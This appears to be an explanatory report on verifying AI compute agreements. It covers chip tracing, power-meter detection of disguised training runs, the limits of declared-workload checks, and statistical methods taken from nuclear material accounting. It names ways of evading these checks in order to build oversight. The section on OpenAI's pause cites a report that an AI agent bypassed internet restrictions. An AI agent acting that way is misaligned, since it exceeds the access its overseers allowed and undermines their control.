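The most specific estimates of what this approach could achieve come from *AI 2040*, a scenario that forecasters at the AI Futures Project published in July 2026. In its Plan A, the United States and China agree to delay superintelligence until 2040. Neither country trusts the other, so each has to be able to find the other's chips.

Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), a blog post by a contributor to the scenario, reports that the group expects to be able to track down 98.5% of existing chips. Most of them are in data centers too large to hide, and investigators would trace the rest through the customer records of companies such as Nvidia and TSMC. The chips would then move to licensed sites that both countries could inspect. Auditors in the chip factories would make sure new chips went there too.

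In its supplement on covert projects, the group gives a range for what China could still obtain. A competent effort to divert chips, starting a year before the agreement, would end up with between 0.1% and 1.4% of the world's AI computing (an 80% interval). The estimate depends on several conditions:

- The United States carries out its side of the plan competently.
- China has one year to prepare. With three years it could presumably divert more.
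- The United States gets no "unambiguous" evidence of a violation. It might still have good reasons for suspicion.
- The figure is for the start of the agreement and doesn't count the chance that someone finds the project later.

The 98.5% figure leaves 1.5% untraced, close to the top of the supplement's range, so the two are roughly consistent. But Astral Codex Ten also applies the 98.5% to China's own chips, which is a much stronger claim. Epoch AI's figures give China about 2 million of the world's 22 million H100e at the end of 2025. Hiding 1.4% of the world's computing power would have meant hiding about 300,000 H100e, or 15% of China's total, so inspectors could have traced 98.5% of the world's chips and still missed a large share of China's.

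A small percentage of the world's computing power can also be a large amount. The AI Futures Project's median estimate for the hidden project is 1.5 million H100e, in a scenario where the world has about 200 million at the start of 2029. At the example developer's speed, that would be enough for more than 1,600 runs of 10^25 FLOP a year. The group accepts this because it cares about how far the hidden project lags behind the rest of the world, and it calculates that a state with such a small share would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage. An overseer trying to enforce a fixed limit of 10^25 FLOP would consider the same result a failure.

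Nobody has tested these estimates against a real search. The group says that its members had different intuitions about covert projects and that it remains substantially uncertain. The group's range could be too low, since smugglers acquired 3% of the world's stock, which is more than twice the range's upper end. But they did so over several years, when enforcement was much weaker than Plan A assumes.

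### Reasons to doubt that outsiders would notice

Sceptics can point to areas of computing that outsiders barely see. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* estimates the country's computing from demand, by adding up what different users would need. It assigns 45,000 H100e to a miscellaneous category that includes government surveillance, industrial systems and military-related work. The analyst is least confident in this number because military use of AI leaves "essentially no public trace". If the figure were too low by half, the uncounted chips could complete about 50 runs of 10^25 FLOP a year.

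A state can also help keep chips off the records. Buckley and Barnes report in *China's spies set sights on AI semiconductors years before Nvidia scandal* that China's Ministry of State Security has a team that helps Chinese companies acquire advanced chips and smuggle them into the country. Their sources are anonymous current and former officials of other governments, and China has rejected related allegations of espionage. If the report is right, investigators who trace chips through shipping papers have to contend with a professional intelligence service.

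Western governments may not be well prepared to find undeclared data centers. IFP recommends that American intelligence agencies develop and deploy ways to monitor AI computing unilaterally, which suggests that their present methods fall short. Public evidence can't settle whether they do, because an agency that could find hidden data centers would have good reason to keep that secret.

Undeclared training may become harder to detect over time, because training a given model takes less and less hardware. Astral Codex Ten expects that an agreement between states that don't trust each other will become impossible once someone can train a dangerous AI on the kind of computers a university owns. A few machines in scattered locations would then be enough, and a search for buildings would not find them.

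A hidden data center has to stay hidden for as long as it runs, since investigators need to find it only once. A large project needs engineers, electricity and replacement chips for years, and every month someone has another chance to notice it or talk about it. In the online discussion of the scenario, one critic of Plan A put the chance that espionage would uncover a covert project at over 70%, and argued that its chips would mostly break within about five years. Both estimates are one person's guesses.

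### What nuclear inspectors missed

Nuclear inspectors have faced the same problem for decades. Under safeguards agreements that many states signed from the 1970s onward, a state declares its nuclear material and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks the declaration with inspections, seals, cameras and measurements. Until the early 1990s, inspectors concentrated on declared material at declared sites. They were reasonably good at confirming that it was all there, but they had few ways to find out whether a state had more.

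During the 1980s, inspectors regularly visited Iraq's nuclear research center at Tuwaitha and found the declared material in order. After the 1991 Gulf War, they learned that Iraq had been running a large secret program to enrich uranium. Some of the work had taken place at Tuwaitha, in buildings Iraq hadn't shown them, and the rest at sites it had never declared. An AI overseer who checked every chip in a developer's declared halls could likewise miss undeclared halls at the same site and undeclared data centers elsewhere.

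North Korea is a more encouraging case. In 1992, inspectors took samples at its declared facilities in Yongbyon and found that the results didn't fit the country's account of how much plutonium it had separated. American satellite images also showed two places that seemed to hold undeclared waste. The IAEA asked to inspect them, North Korea refused, and in March 1993 it announced that it would leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Inspectors had compared the declaration with physical evidence and shown that it was wrong, but without access they couldn't establish how much plutonium was missing.

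The IAEA responded with the Additional Protocol of 1997. States that accept it must declare more of their nuclear industry and let inspectors into more places at short notice, and the IAEA can take environmental samples to look for undeclared work. Even so, an Iranian opposition group made the enrichment site at Natanz public in 2002, and the IAEA learned of a suspected reactor in Syria only after Israel had bombed it in 2007. Informants and national intelligence agencies remain important for finding undeclared sites.

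Enriching uranium or separating plutonium can leave tiny particles that a laboratory can identify years later, whereas an AI training run leaves no such traces in its surroundings. But a state can mine its own uranium, while very few can make their own advanced chips, which strengthens the case for starting with chips.

### Searching for a company's undeclared sites

Much of this also applies to a private developer. Its hidden site would need chips and power, a small site would be hard to spot from above, and an overseer who inspected its declared sites would learn little about whether it had others. A search that found nothing would be weak evidence that no hidden site existed, unless the overseer knew how likely the search was to find one.

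The AI Futures Project's percentages don't apply to companies, because they describe what a government could do with a year's preparation and control over its own institutions. Even the bottom of the range, 0.1% of the world's computing, would have been about 22,000 H100e at the end of 2025. Epoch AI estimates that an AI data center has a capital cost of $38 billion per gigawatt of IT power, so a site with that many H100s would cost about $1.2 billion. A company would have to keep that spending out of its accounts, and its auditors, lenders, builders and chip suppliers would each have records of part of it. The smaller site with 3,600 H100s would cost about $200 million, which a very large company could hide more easily among its other investments.

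A company also can't order a utility to hide its records or a local government to hide a permit. A national regulator with the necessary powers could require utilities to list every connection above 5 MW and data center owners to name their tenants. It could then check the list against chip deliveries and visit the sites that nobody could explain. This would be slow the first time, but much cheaper than searching the country by satellite, and in later years the regulator would need to check only what had changed.

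With such a list, the hardest part would probably be working out who owned or used each site. A developer's undeclared data center is likely to be an ordinary building with ordinary permits, in the name of a landlord, a cloud company or an affiliate. The regulator would need ownership records and the tenant's contract more than another satellite image.

Sites abroad are harder to find, because the regulator can't compel a foreign utility or landlord to answer. If the host government cooperates, the regulator can ask it for the same lists. If the host government helps the developer hide the site, the search becomes much like looking for a state's covert project, and the regulator would have to rely mainly on chip suppliers, informants and intelligence agencies.

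## Telling training from inference

Even if an overseer knew every site a developer used and all the totals matched, the developer could still have misdescribed what its chips were doing. Suppose the developer with 100,000 H100s declares that 600 million of its 876 million chip-hours went to serving customers. If it actually used 100 million of those for training, it could have completed 12 undeclared runs of 10^25 FLOP. Its cloud bills and chip count would be the same, so reconciling them with the declaration would show no discrepancy.

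Telling training from inference matters because the EU's duties for AI developers depend on how much computing went into training, and some proposed treaties would restrict training but allow inference. The overseer therefore needs records that differ between the two.

### Signs of each workload

In an ordinary training run, all the chips work on the same step at the same time. They calculate how to adjust the model's parameters, exchange the results so that every copy of the model stays identical, and start the next step. They draw more power while calculating than while waiting for the exchange.

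*Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) models this cycle using published measurements. Each step takes about a second. The calculation takes up 55–80% of that time, and power then drops by about 30% during the exchange. Because thousands of chips do this in unison, the whole building's power rises and falls with them.

During inference, requests arrive at different times and the serving software adds and removes them at every step, so the chips share no common rhythm and their fluctuations largely cancel out. Over a day, the load tends to follow customers' waking hours, while a training run can draw steady average power for weeks. The daily pattern is a weak sign, though, because a company may have customers in every time zone or process bulk jobs at night.

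Training and inference also differ in how much data the chips exchange. In training a model with 100 billion parameters, one full set of adjustments to the parameters is about 200 GB at two bytes per parameter, and the chips may exchange it at every step. In inference, a token of text takes only a few bytes, so a service that generates 100,000 tokens a second sends its customers less than 1 MB a second. The chips that share one copy of the model exchange much more than that among themselves, but they send little to chips running other copies.

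In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) suggest using this difference to prevent training instead of detecting it. Groups of, say, 128 chips would have fast connections to one another but very slow connections to everything else. The slow connections could carry text but not the data traffic needed for a large training run. Inspectors would have to check the cabling but wouldn't need to see any code. The method suits a site set aside for inference, because the developer couldn't switch those chips back to large-scale training when demand for inference fell.

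Job length and cluster size also help distinguish training from inference. A large training run keeps thousands of chips busy on one job for weeks. A company serving a model to customers usually runs many separate copies of it, each on a much smaller group of chips, and can add or remove copies as demand changes.

### Reinforcement learning and training across several sites

These signs fit pre-training best. Reinforcement learning alternates between generating attempts at a task and adjusting the model's parameters. Generating an attempt is the same computation as answering a customer, so the chips appear to be doing inference during that phase. Some developers also run the two phases on separate chips, in which case most of the cluster might never show the periodic pattern of training.

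Reflection spent 7 million chip-hours on reinforcement learning for Beam. An overseer who classified chips by their power draw could have mistaken much of that training for inference run for customers.

Network traffic might still reveal reinforcement learning. Chips that generate attempts need a new copy of the parameters whenever the model changes, perhaps many times a day, whereas chips serving customers can run the same model for weeks. Regular large transfers to chips that otherwise seem to be doing inference would be a good reason to ask the developer about reinforcement learning.

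Splitting a training run across several sites mainly hides its size. At the example developer's speed, a site with 5,000 H100s would need almost two years to perform 10^26 FLOP, so an overseer might dismiss it as too small. Ten such sites working together would need about nine weeks. Scher and Thiergart expect developers to concentrate large runs in a few big data centers unless a rule discourages it. They think overseers might have to monitor even relatively small sites if a treaty banned large runs.

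Each of the ten sites could still show the one-second rhythm if its own chips worked in step, but the overseer could not tell from one site's meter that the others were training the same model. The overseer would need to examine the traffic between sites, which could be light if they exchanged results only occasionally.

### Experiments on individual chips

In 2026, researchers published several tests of how well power and other readings can identify a workload. The first, Rahman and Tajdari's *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (2026), used the counters built into Nvidia chips, which report quantities such as power, temperature and memory use. Rahman and Tajdari read nine counters once a second during 1,404 runs on nine types of chip. The runs included training, inference and other work such as video processing and cryptocurrency mining, and 421 were disguised training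 runs.

Counters have a serious weakness when a developer operates its own chips, because the developer also controls the software that reports them. In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) instead clamped a probe around the power cables of a single H200 and measured the current directly, 10 million times a second. They recorded 930 five-second samples of ordinary work, covering 17 language models and 25 non-AI tasks, and another 680 of disguised training.

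Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, used similar equipment to check instead whether a GPU was running its declared work. His software learned only what the declared work looked like and flagged anything else. He tested it on 23.4 hours of recordings from one H200.

| Experiment | Hardware | Main result | Disguised training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rahman and Tajdari | Nine chip types, up to eight chips per server | 98.2% accuracy in separating training from other work | 43–87% detected in the hardest cases |
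| Gargiulo and Kulp | One H200 | 97% accuracy in separating training, inference and non-AI work | At least 99% detected for three types of disguise, 48–88% for a fourth |
| Kimpson | One H200 | One false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work | At least 99.9% of five-second samples flagged |

Gargiulo and Kulp raised the weakest result, 48–88%, to at least 98% by adding a rule that detects when the chip updates the model's parameters. Their disguises also slowed training by 28–69%, so a developer that used them would need more chip-hours for the same run.

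Even a low error rate per chip produces many false alarms in a large cluster. Rahman and Tajdari's classifier mistook other work for training in about 3% of samples. If the example developer's 100,000 chips were all serving customers, about 3,000 of them would appear to be training at any moment. If each chip raised one false alarm every 8.8 hours, the cluster would produce more than 11,000 an hour. An overseer would have to ignore isolated alarms and look for thousands of chips that raise them together for days. That should be feasible for a large run, though nobody has tried it on a cluster of that size. Rahman and Tajdari did find disguised training easier to detect on several chips than on one.

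A classifier may also fail on work that its designers didn't record. Kimpson tried two versions of Gargiulo and Kulp's classifier on his own recordings. One caught every training run hidden on a chip that was also doing inference, but it also labeled all the work of reading customers' prompts as training. The other mislabeled only 2.4% of the prompt reading but missed one of the hidden runs completely. An overseer couldn't have predicted either result from the published accuracy figures alone.

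Kimpson's own method avoids that problem but needs a complete and honest set of recordings. When he left out idle time, the alarm stayed on for 99.97% of the time the chip was idle. An overseer would notice that failure, but if the recordings accidentally included training, the monitor could miss hidden training without raising any alarm on declared work. Kimpson therefore recommends that the overseer witness the recordings, spread them over several days, and regularly run known training jobs to check that the alarm still works.

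An alarm in his system means only that the chip did something undeclared, and it went off almost continuously during non-AI work as well. His false-alarm rate is uncertain because the test day included less than half an hour of declared inference. The model he used had 168 million parameters, thousands of times fewer than Beam.

None of the three experiments lists reinforcement learning among its main training workloads. The classifiers built by Rahman and Tajdari and by Gargiulo and Kulp both did worst on certain mixtures of training and inference. Honest reinforcement learning also mixes the two, so the classifiers could well perform below their headline figures on it.

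### Estimating the size of a training run

In another 2026 experiment, a researcher tried to estimate how many FLOP a training job used. The researcher ran small artificial training jobs in 88 configurations on a server with two V100s, an Nvidia chip several generations old. The estimates were based on the chips' power draw, their memory activity and the traffic between them.

The median error was 15.1% on jobs that the researcher kept out of the calibration. It fell to 12.9% with power alone and to 10.4% when a small neural network replaced the simple formula. When the researcher altered the jobs to mislead the estimator, the median error rose to about 25%, and the worst estimate was 41% too low. An error that large would make a run of 1.6 × 10^25 FLOP appear to be under the EU threshold.

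The 10.4% error for honest jobs is encouraging because it is well within the 30% that the European Commission allows developers. But the readings came from the chips' own software, and the same person designed both the estimator and the attempts to fool it. The estimator's data also came only from training jobs, so an overseer would have to establish that a job was training before using the estimator.

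### A meter for the whole site

Probes on 100,000 chips would be expensive and intrusive, so Kimpson, Baker and Graham studied using a single meter on a site's power supply. Their software looks for the one-second rhythm of training and tracks changes in its speed. In five-minute samples of simulated power data, the software detected at least 96% of undisguised training runs, with a false-alarm rate of 1%.

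The meter has to take at least two readings a second, each averaged over no more than half a second. When it took only one reading a second, detection fell to 33%. A utility's interval meter is hundreds of times slower. The utility's ordinary data can't replace a dedicated meter, because a 15-minute reading averages about 900 training steps into one number and the rhythm of the steps disappears.

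A false-alarm rate of 1% per five-minute sample would produce about three false alarms a day at every site. Kimpson and colleagues reduced this to roughly one per thousand days by combining evidence from successive samples. At that rate, the software detected 87% of runs within a day under the most effective disguise they tried. In a small training experiment, the same disguise increased the computing needed to get an equally good model by 93%.

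The software still found every run that used at least a fifth of the site's AI power. At the example developer's site, a fifth of the power would supply about 20,000 chips, which could complete a run of 10^25 FLOP in 17 days. Kimpson and colleagues did not test smaller runs. With 5,000 chips, the same run would take 66 days and might not stand out from other work.

Some legitimate activities can also produce a regular rhythm, including bulk inference jobs, servers that only read prompts, and the chips' own power management. Data center equipment that protects the grid from sudden swings in power demand can weaken the rhythm of training that nobody is trying to hide. The overseer would then need a meter on the chips' side of that equipment.

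All of these results come from simulated data. Kimpson and colleagues based the simulated training data on published measurements, but they designed the inference data themselves and haven't checked it against a real service. The false-alarm rate depends on the inference data, so it could be quite different at a real site. The researchers plan to test the method on real multi-chip training but didn't yet have the hardware.

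### Comparing declared work with sensor readings

Baker and colleagues propose a check that doesn't require recognizing training directly. The developer would declare every large job, and the overseer would verify the descriptions by re-running random pieces of those jobs on chips that both sides trust. Sensors at the servers would measure power and other physical signals, which the overseer would compare with what all the declared jobs together should have produced.

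Undeclared work could then show up in three ways. The declared jobs might seem to have taken too long, the chips might have used more power than those jobs needed, or the pattern of the sensor readings might not match the one produced by re-running the jobs. If the developer claimed to have served customers for a month but had instead trained a model, the two patterns would probably differ.

Baker and colleagues list several problems that researchers would have to solve first:

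- Someone has to predict how efficiently a given job should run on a given cluster, and how much power it should draw. Without a good prediction, a developer can explain missing chip-hours as poor utilization.
- The overseer needs tests for code and data that a developer has prepared specifically to pass the re-run.
- Engineers have to design and manufacture suitable sensors, along with server enclosures that resist tampering.
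- The overseer needs a separate cluster that is secure enough for the developer to trust it with its code.

The sensors must also be acceptable to developers who fear espionage. Baker and colleagues suggest simple, open designs that both sides inspect, with strict limits on how much data can leave the site.

The first problem remains difficult even with a perfect power meter. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, calculate how much hidden computing a power reading leaves room for. The amount depends on how precisely the overseer knows the energy cost of each operation:

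hidden operations ≤ (declared operations × uncertainty in energy per operation + uncertainty in overhead energy) ÷ lowest energy per hidden operation

Suppose a developer declares 10^27 operations, each of which could plausibly have used 1.0 to 1.2 picojoules (trillionths of a joule), and a hidden operation uses at least 1.0. Even with no uncertainty about overhead, the energy reading would be consistent with up to 2 × 10^26 hidden operations, or 20 runs of 10^25 FLOP. The hidden work also has to fit into the time the declared work leaves free.

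Measurements of Nvidia's A100, an older chip, suggest that hidden work could at worst equal 116% of the machine's maximum in the declared number format. The figure can exceed 100% because the hidden work might use a faster format. The worst case falls to 5.9% under the strictest conditions that Kimpson and colleagues considered, which include re-running the declared work under the same operating conditions. If that percentage also held for the example developer's H100s, the hidden work could reach about 1.8 × 10^26 operations a year, enough for 18 runs.

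A power meter is therefore better at showing the rhythm of a large run than at proving that no extra computing occurred. The evidence for both conclusions comes from a small group of researchers. Baker helped write both papers on power meters, Kulp worked on the 2025 proposal and one of the chip experiments, and both H200 experiments used equipment hosted by the same company. Independent teams should repeat the tests before a regulator relies on the results.

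### OpenAI's pause, record by record

In September 2026, OpenAI said it would pause "all other training, evaluation, and inference with tool-use (defined broadly)" for its most capable models, according to Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026). An overseer might want to confirm such a pause independently. Suppose the training had been at Abilene, where Oracle says GPT-6 Astra was trained, and OpenAI used the same chips to serve customers during the pause.

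| Record | What would change | What it can say about the type of work |
|---|---|---|
| Monthly cloud bills | Nothing, if OpenAI had reserved the chips | Nothing |
| Monthly electricity bills | The total would probably fall | Very little, since idle chips or cooler weather could have the same effect |
| Interval meters | A daily rise and fall might replace a steady load | A hint, which bulk work at night could hide |
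| Provider's cluster logs | Traffic across thousands of chips would give way to traffic within small groups | Good evidence, if the provider kept the logs and the overseer can trust them |
| Fast on-site power meter | The one-second rhythm would fade | Good evidence about large synchronized runs, but not about which model was training |
| Probes on individual chips | The pattern of parameter updates would disappear | Potentially the most detail, but untested on large clusters |

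Chip sales records and satellite images would stay the same too, because the chips would still be there and the cooling fans would still be turning.

The fall in electricity use could be noticeable. Kimpson and colleagues assume in their simulation that a chip serving customers averages about half of its peak draw above a fixed overhead, compared with roughly 90% for training. Rahman and Tajdari cite data from Microsoft's cloud that also shows lower power use for inference. If OpenAI had announced the pause and Abilene's electricity use hadn't changed, the overseer would have reason to ask for more detailed records.

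Oracle's logs would probably be the best evidence available without new equipment, but their detail depends on how Oracle rents out the chips. *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* (2026) points out that virtualization, which lets several customers share the same hardware, hides low-level readings and makes it hard to tell which customer's work is running. This should be less of a problem at a site where one customer rents whole buildings.

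The pause, as worded, would be harder to verify than a complete halt. OpenAI could keep training smaller models, so the power data might still show the pattern of training. The pause would cover reinforcement learning in which a model practices using tools, but much of that work looks like ordinary inference, so stopping it might change the readings very little. Power meters also could not show whether a customer's request involved tool use, so the overseer would need OpenAI's software logs or access to its staff to find out.

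The overseer would have the advantage of knowing when the pause was supposed to start. It could compare the same chips before and after that date, so many of the uncertainties about chip type, cooling and normal power draw would cancel out. But OpenAI could have stopped training at Abilene and continued elsewhere, so the overseer would have to make the same comparison at every large cluster the company uses.

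## Combining the records: how large an undeclared run could stay hidden

Even an honest developer's declaration won't match the outside records exactly, so an overseer has to decide how large a gap counts as evidence of hidden work. The developer with 100,000 H100s could hide three or four runs a year of 10^25 FLOP each from an overseer with very good usage logs, and about 150 from one with only satellite images.

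### Nuclear material accounting

Nuclear inspectors have the same problem with plutonium, which sticks to pipes and is hard to measure in waste. At plants that handle it in bulk, they calculate a balance for each period:

opening inventory + transfers in − transfers out − closing inventory = material unaccounted for

The chip balance is much like the material balance that nuclear inspectors use to check for missing material. Sandia National Laboratories' *MUF and SigmaMUF*, part of the documentation for a software tool that does these calculations, explains that the result should be zero if nothing is missing. In practice, measurement errors keep it from ever being zero, so inspectors ask whether it is larger than those errors could plausibly explain.

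For computing, the equivalent is:

residual = chip-hours in the outside record − chip-hours the declared work should have needed

The standard error of the residual, written σ, describes how far it typically strays from zero when the developer has hidden nothing. About two-thirds of honest residuals fall within one standard error of zero. If the record and the declared figure have unrelated errors, the combined error is:

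σ = √(σ_record² + σ_declared²)

To keep the arithmetic simple, assume for now that the overseer knows exactly how many chip-hours the declared work needed.

### Deriving the smallest detectable residual

Bonner, Burr and colleagues (2017), in *Comprehensive Uncertainty Quantification in Nuclear Safeguards*, set out a standard test for missing material. It works as follows for the example developer, whose 876 million chip-hours produce 1.1 × 10^27 FLOP a year:

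1. Suppose the usage logs have a standard error of 1%, or 8.76 million chip-hours. If the developer is honest, the residual follows a bell curve centered on zero.
2. Decide how many false alarms to accept. On a bell curve, 5% of results are more than 1.645 standard errors above the center. For a false-alarm rate of 5%, the overseer should investigate any residual above 1.645σ, or 14.4 million chip-hours.
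3. Now suppose the developer has hidden some work. The curve keeps its shape, but its center moves up by the amount hidden. To catch the developer 95% of the time, 95% of the curve must be above the alarm level, so its center must be 1.645σ above that level.
4. The hidden work must therefore total 1.645σ + 1.645σ = 3.29σ. With a 1% error, that is 28.8 million chip-hours, or 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP.

The overseer might still catch a smaller amount of hidden work, but can't count on it. The table shows the chance of an alarm for different amounts.

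| Hidden FLOP in the year | Chance of an alarm with a 1% error | Chance of an alarm with a 5% error |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5% | 5% |
| 10^25 | 23% | 7% |
| 3.6 × 10^25 | 95% | 16% |
| 10^26 | Almost 100% | 57% |
| 1.8 × 10^26 | Almost 100% | 95% |

With a 5% error, a single hidden run at the EU threshold is barely more likely to raise an alarm than no hidden run.

### Logs, meters and images

The 1% error for logs and the 5% error for metered load are assumptions. One percent is plausible for a provider that bills by the second or the hour, but small mistakes can cause an error that large. For example, if the overseer misdated the start of 12,000 chips by a month, the total would be off by 1%.

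Five percent is probably optimistic for metered load unless the overseer has calibrated the servers' power. In the earlier meter example, lowering the assumed average draw from 85% to 80% of rated power raised the estimate by 6%.

Throughput varies somewhat even in well-run clusters. Baker and colleagues cite Meta's report that it varied by 1–2% with the time of day during Llama 3 training. An overseer who briefly measured throughput at one time of day and applied that figure to the whole year could introduce an error as large as the one assumed for the logs.

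For images, there is a published error to start from. Epoch AI finds that 80% of its IT power estimates are within a factor of 1.4 of the true value. An error of this kind multiplies the estimate, so it makes sense to apply the bell curve to the estimate's logarithm (a "lognormal" error). On a bell curve, 80% of results are within 1.28 standard errors of the center, which gives:

- σ = ln 1.4 ÷ 1.28 = 0.263
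- smallest detectable ratio = e^(3.29 × 0.263) ≈ 2.4

The example developer declares 145 MW of IT power. The overseer should investigate if it estimates more than about 223 MW from the satellite image, but it would reliably get an estimate that high only if the site really had about 344 MW. The extra 199 MW or so could power 137,000 more H100s, which could perform 1.5 × 10^27 FLOP a year, so the developer could hide more computing than it declared.

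### A site with one million H100e

These errors are percentages, so the amount of compute they can hide grows with the size of the site. If a site with one million H100e does ten times as much useful work as the example developer, a 1% error could hide 3.6 × 10^26 FLOP a year, or 36 runs at the EU threshold. A 5% error could hide 1.8 × 10^27 FLOP a year.

Nuclear inspectors had almost the same difficulty at Rokkasho, a large Japanese plant built to separate plutonium from spent fuel. Lyman (2005), in *Can Nuclear Fuel Production in Iran and Elsewhere Be Safeguarded Against Diversion?*, reports a calculation by Marvin Miller of MIT using the IAEA's former formula, also 3.29 times the relative error times the plant's throughput. With a 1% error and one inventory a year, the smallest detectable loss was 246 kg of plutonium.

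The IAEA wanted to detect the loss of 8 kg of plutonium, which it calls a "significant quantity", so more than 30 such quantities could have gone missing without reliable detection. The two results are so similar because 8 kg was about 0.1% of the plant's annual plutonium, and a run of 10^25 FLOP is about 0.1% of what a million H100s can do in a year.

The estimate for one million H100e would improve if the chips were spread over ten sites with unrelated errors, because logs that were too high at some sites would partly offset logs that were too low at others. The total error would be about 3.2 times (the square root of 10) that of one site, rather than 10 times, and the smallest detectable amount would fall from 3.6 × 10^26 to about 1.1 × 10^26 FLOP.

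Statisticians call such unrelated errors "random". "Systematic" errors have a common cause, such as billing software that miscounts the same way everywhere, so they don't cancel out no matter how many sites the overseer adds up.

### When the declared work is uncertain too

The only error considered so far is in the outside record. But the overseer also has to estimate how many chip-hours the declared runs needed, which depends on the runs' utilization.

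Suppose the overseer knows the developer's throughput to within a standard error of 10%. Combining this with the 1% error in the logs gives:

√(1² + 10²) ≈ 10.05%

The smallest detectable amount rises tenfold, to 3.6 × 10^26 FLOP. Even perfect logs would hardly help, because nearly all of the uncertainty is about utilization. Having the developer repeat part of the training while the overseer watches would help much more. If this reduced the throughput error to 2%, the overseer could detect as little as 8.1 × 10^25 FLOP. That is probably a fairer estimate of what good logs can achieve than 3.6 × 10^25.

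Baker and colleagues consider a stricter rule, under which the overseer assumes that the developer ran its declared work efficiently. This stops a developer from hiding computing by claiming poor utilization, but an honest developer with inefficient software may fail the test. If the overseer assumed 40% utilization and the developer achieved 35%, the declared work would account for 767 million chip-hours. The other 109 million, more than seven times the alarm level, would look like hidden work.

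To avoid this, they suggest that the overseer base its assumption on what developers can achieve in practice. The overseer could also help developers reach that level, possibly with compensation.

Measuring operations directly wouldn't fully solve the problem either. During training, chips often recalculate intermediate results because storing them would take too much memory. The measured count would therefore exceed the number implied by the model's size, and an overseer might mistake the difference for hidden work. Baker and colleagues suggest capping this recalculation. A strict cap would make honest training less efficient, but it wouldn't affect ordinary inference, which doesn't need the recalculation.

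### When a second record helps

A second record helps most when it is about as accurate as the first and has unrelated errors. Averaging two such records, each with a 5% error, reduces the error to 3.5% and the smallest detectable amount from 1.8 × 10^26 to 1.3 × 10^26 FLOP. But adding a meter with a 5% error to logs with a 1% error reduces the error only to 0.98%, even with the best possible weighting.

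Combining records helps less when they depend on the same assumption. Suppose two records each have a 5% error, made up of a 4% error they share, perhaps from the PUE, and a 3% error that is independent between them. Averaging them leaves a 4.5% error and a smallest detectable amount of 1.6 × 10^26 FLOP. Adding more such records can't bring the error below the 4% they share.

Two records can give the same wrong estimate if the overseer assumes the wrong chip type. For example, the overseer might think a site has H100s when it has GB300s. If the meter and the cooling equipment both indicate 145 MW, dividing by the power of an H100 gives 100,000 chips each time, but the site's real capacity is about 175,000 H100e. A supplier's invoice would correct the mistake, because it lists the chips without relying on the site's power.

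Several of Epoch AI's estimates for one site may depend on the same default PUE or inferred chip type, so an overseer should check for this before treating them as independent evidence.

A less accurate record can still reveal a false one. The 1% error covers honest mistakes in the logs, but not deliberate deletions. If a developer removed 10% of its chip-hours from the logs, a meter with a 5% error would have a 64% chance of raising an alarm.

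The overseer could also test the logs against surprise readings from random chips throughout the year. *An Overview of Statistical Methods used in Nuclear Safeguards*, by Burr, Bonner and colleagues, describes a similar check, in which nuclear inspectors re-measure a sample of the items that a plant has declared. If the developer had recorded 28.8 million hidden chip-hours as idle time, 3.3% of readings would show a busy chip that was logged as idle. A hundred readings would have a 96% chance of including at least one such mismatch.

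When extrapolating from the sample, the overseer should allow for more error than it would expect from honest logs. *Notes on the MUF-D statistic*, which analyzes the comparison nuclear inspectors make, warns that falsified data make the results vary more. One sample might include several false entries and another none.

### Monthly and yearly checks

Checking the records every month makes a short hidden run easier to find, because its chip-hours are a larger share of a month's total than of a year's.

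Suppose the logs' errors are random from month to month and add up to 1% over the year. If the overseer kept the 5% false-alarm rate for each of 12 monthly tests, an honest developer would have a 46% chance of at least one false alarm. The overseer therefore has to raise the monthly alarm level to keep the yearly rate at 5%. The table compares the two approaches on that basis.

| Hidden work | Chance of an alarm from monthly checks | Chance of an alarm from a yearly check |
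|---|---|---|
| 1.4 × 10^25 FLOP in one month | 95% | 34% |
| 1.4 × 10^25 FLOP spread evenly over the year | 13% | 34% |
| 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP in one month | Almost 100% | 95% |
| 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP spread evenly over the year | 43% | 95% |

A developer that knew the overseer checked each month separately would spread its hidden work over the year. According to Sandia National Laboratories, researchers had shown by the 1980s that the best test for a slow loss of unknown pattern uses the balance for the whole period and ignores the intermediate balances. Likewise, the best test uses the balance for the whole plant rather than separate balances for smaller areas. Checking each of an AI developer's buildings separately would help locate hidden work, but could make it harder to notice work spread thinly across all of them.

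The overseer can use both kinds of check on the same monthly data. Bonner and colleagues tested a method that keeps a running total of the residuals, subtracts a fixed allowance each month, and resets the total to zero if it becomes negative. They ran two of these totals together, one to catch sudden losses and the other to catch slow ones.

In a simulation of a nuclear plant, material equal to 0.3 monthly standard errors disappeared every month for a year. When an error in one month tended to reverse in the next, testing each month alone caught the loss 7% of the time, while a pair of running totals caught it 74% of the time. When errors tended to go in the same direction all year, the running totals caught the loss only 10% of the time, and even a test designed with advance knowledge of the loss pattern caught it only 15% of the time.

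If an overseer uses the same wrong PUE or utilization every month, it should expect a result closer to the second case. More frequent checks and better statistics can't remove this error, so the overseer would do better to put its effort into calibrating those two values.

Monthly checks also give earlier warning than yearly ones. At Thorp, a British reprocessing plant, a leaking pipe released solution containing about 190 kg of plutonium. According to Lyman, the plant's accountants noticed a discrepancy only eight months after the leak began, though they were the first to find signs of it. A yearly check of an AI developer could likewise find a hidden run only long after the developer had finished and copied the model.

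### Many small residuals

A developer could also keep each residual small enough that it is unlikely to raise an alarm. Suppose it has ten sites with 100,000 H100s each and hides one run of 10^25 FLOP at each. With a 1% error, each site's own test has only a 23% chance of raising an alarm.

Adding the ten residuals would give an 89% chance of detection if the sites' errors were unrelated. If all ten logs had the same systematic error, the chance would still be only 23%. The overseer should therefore test the total as well as each site, and investigate residuals that repeatedly have the same sign, even if none is large enough to raise an alarm.

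The same thing can happen over time. At the Tokai reprocessing plant in Japan, the gap between the plutonium estimated to have arrived and the amount measured had grown to 206 kg by January 2003, nearly 3% of all the plutonium the plant had processed since 1977. A few months later, Japan said that 147 kg was in waste or had decayed, leaving 59 kg unexplained. Lyman doubted that anyone could know the figures so precisely.

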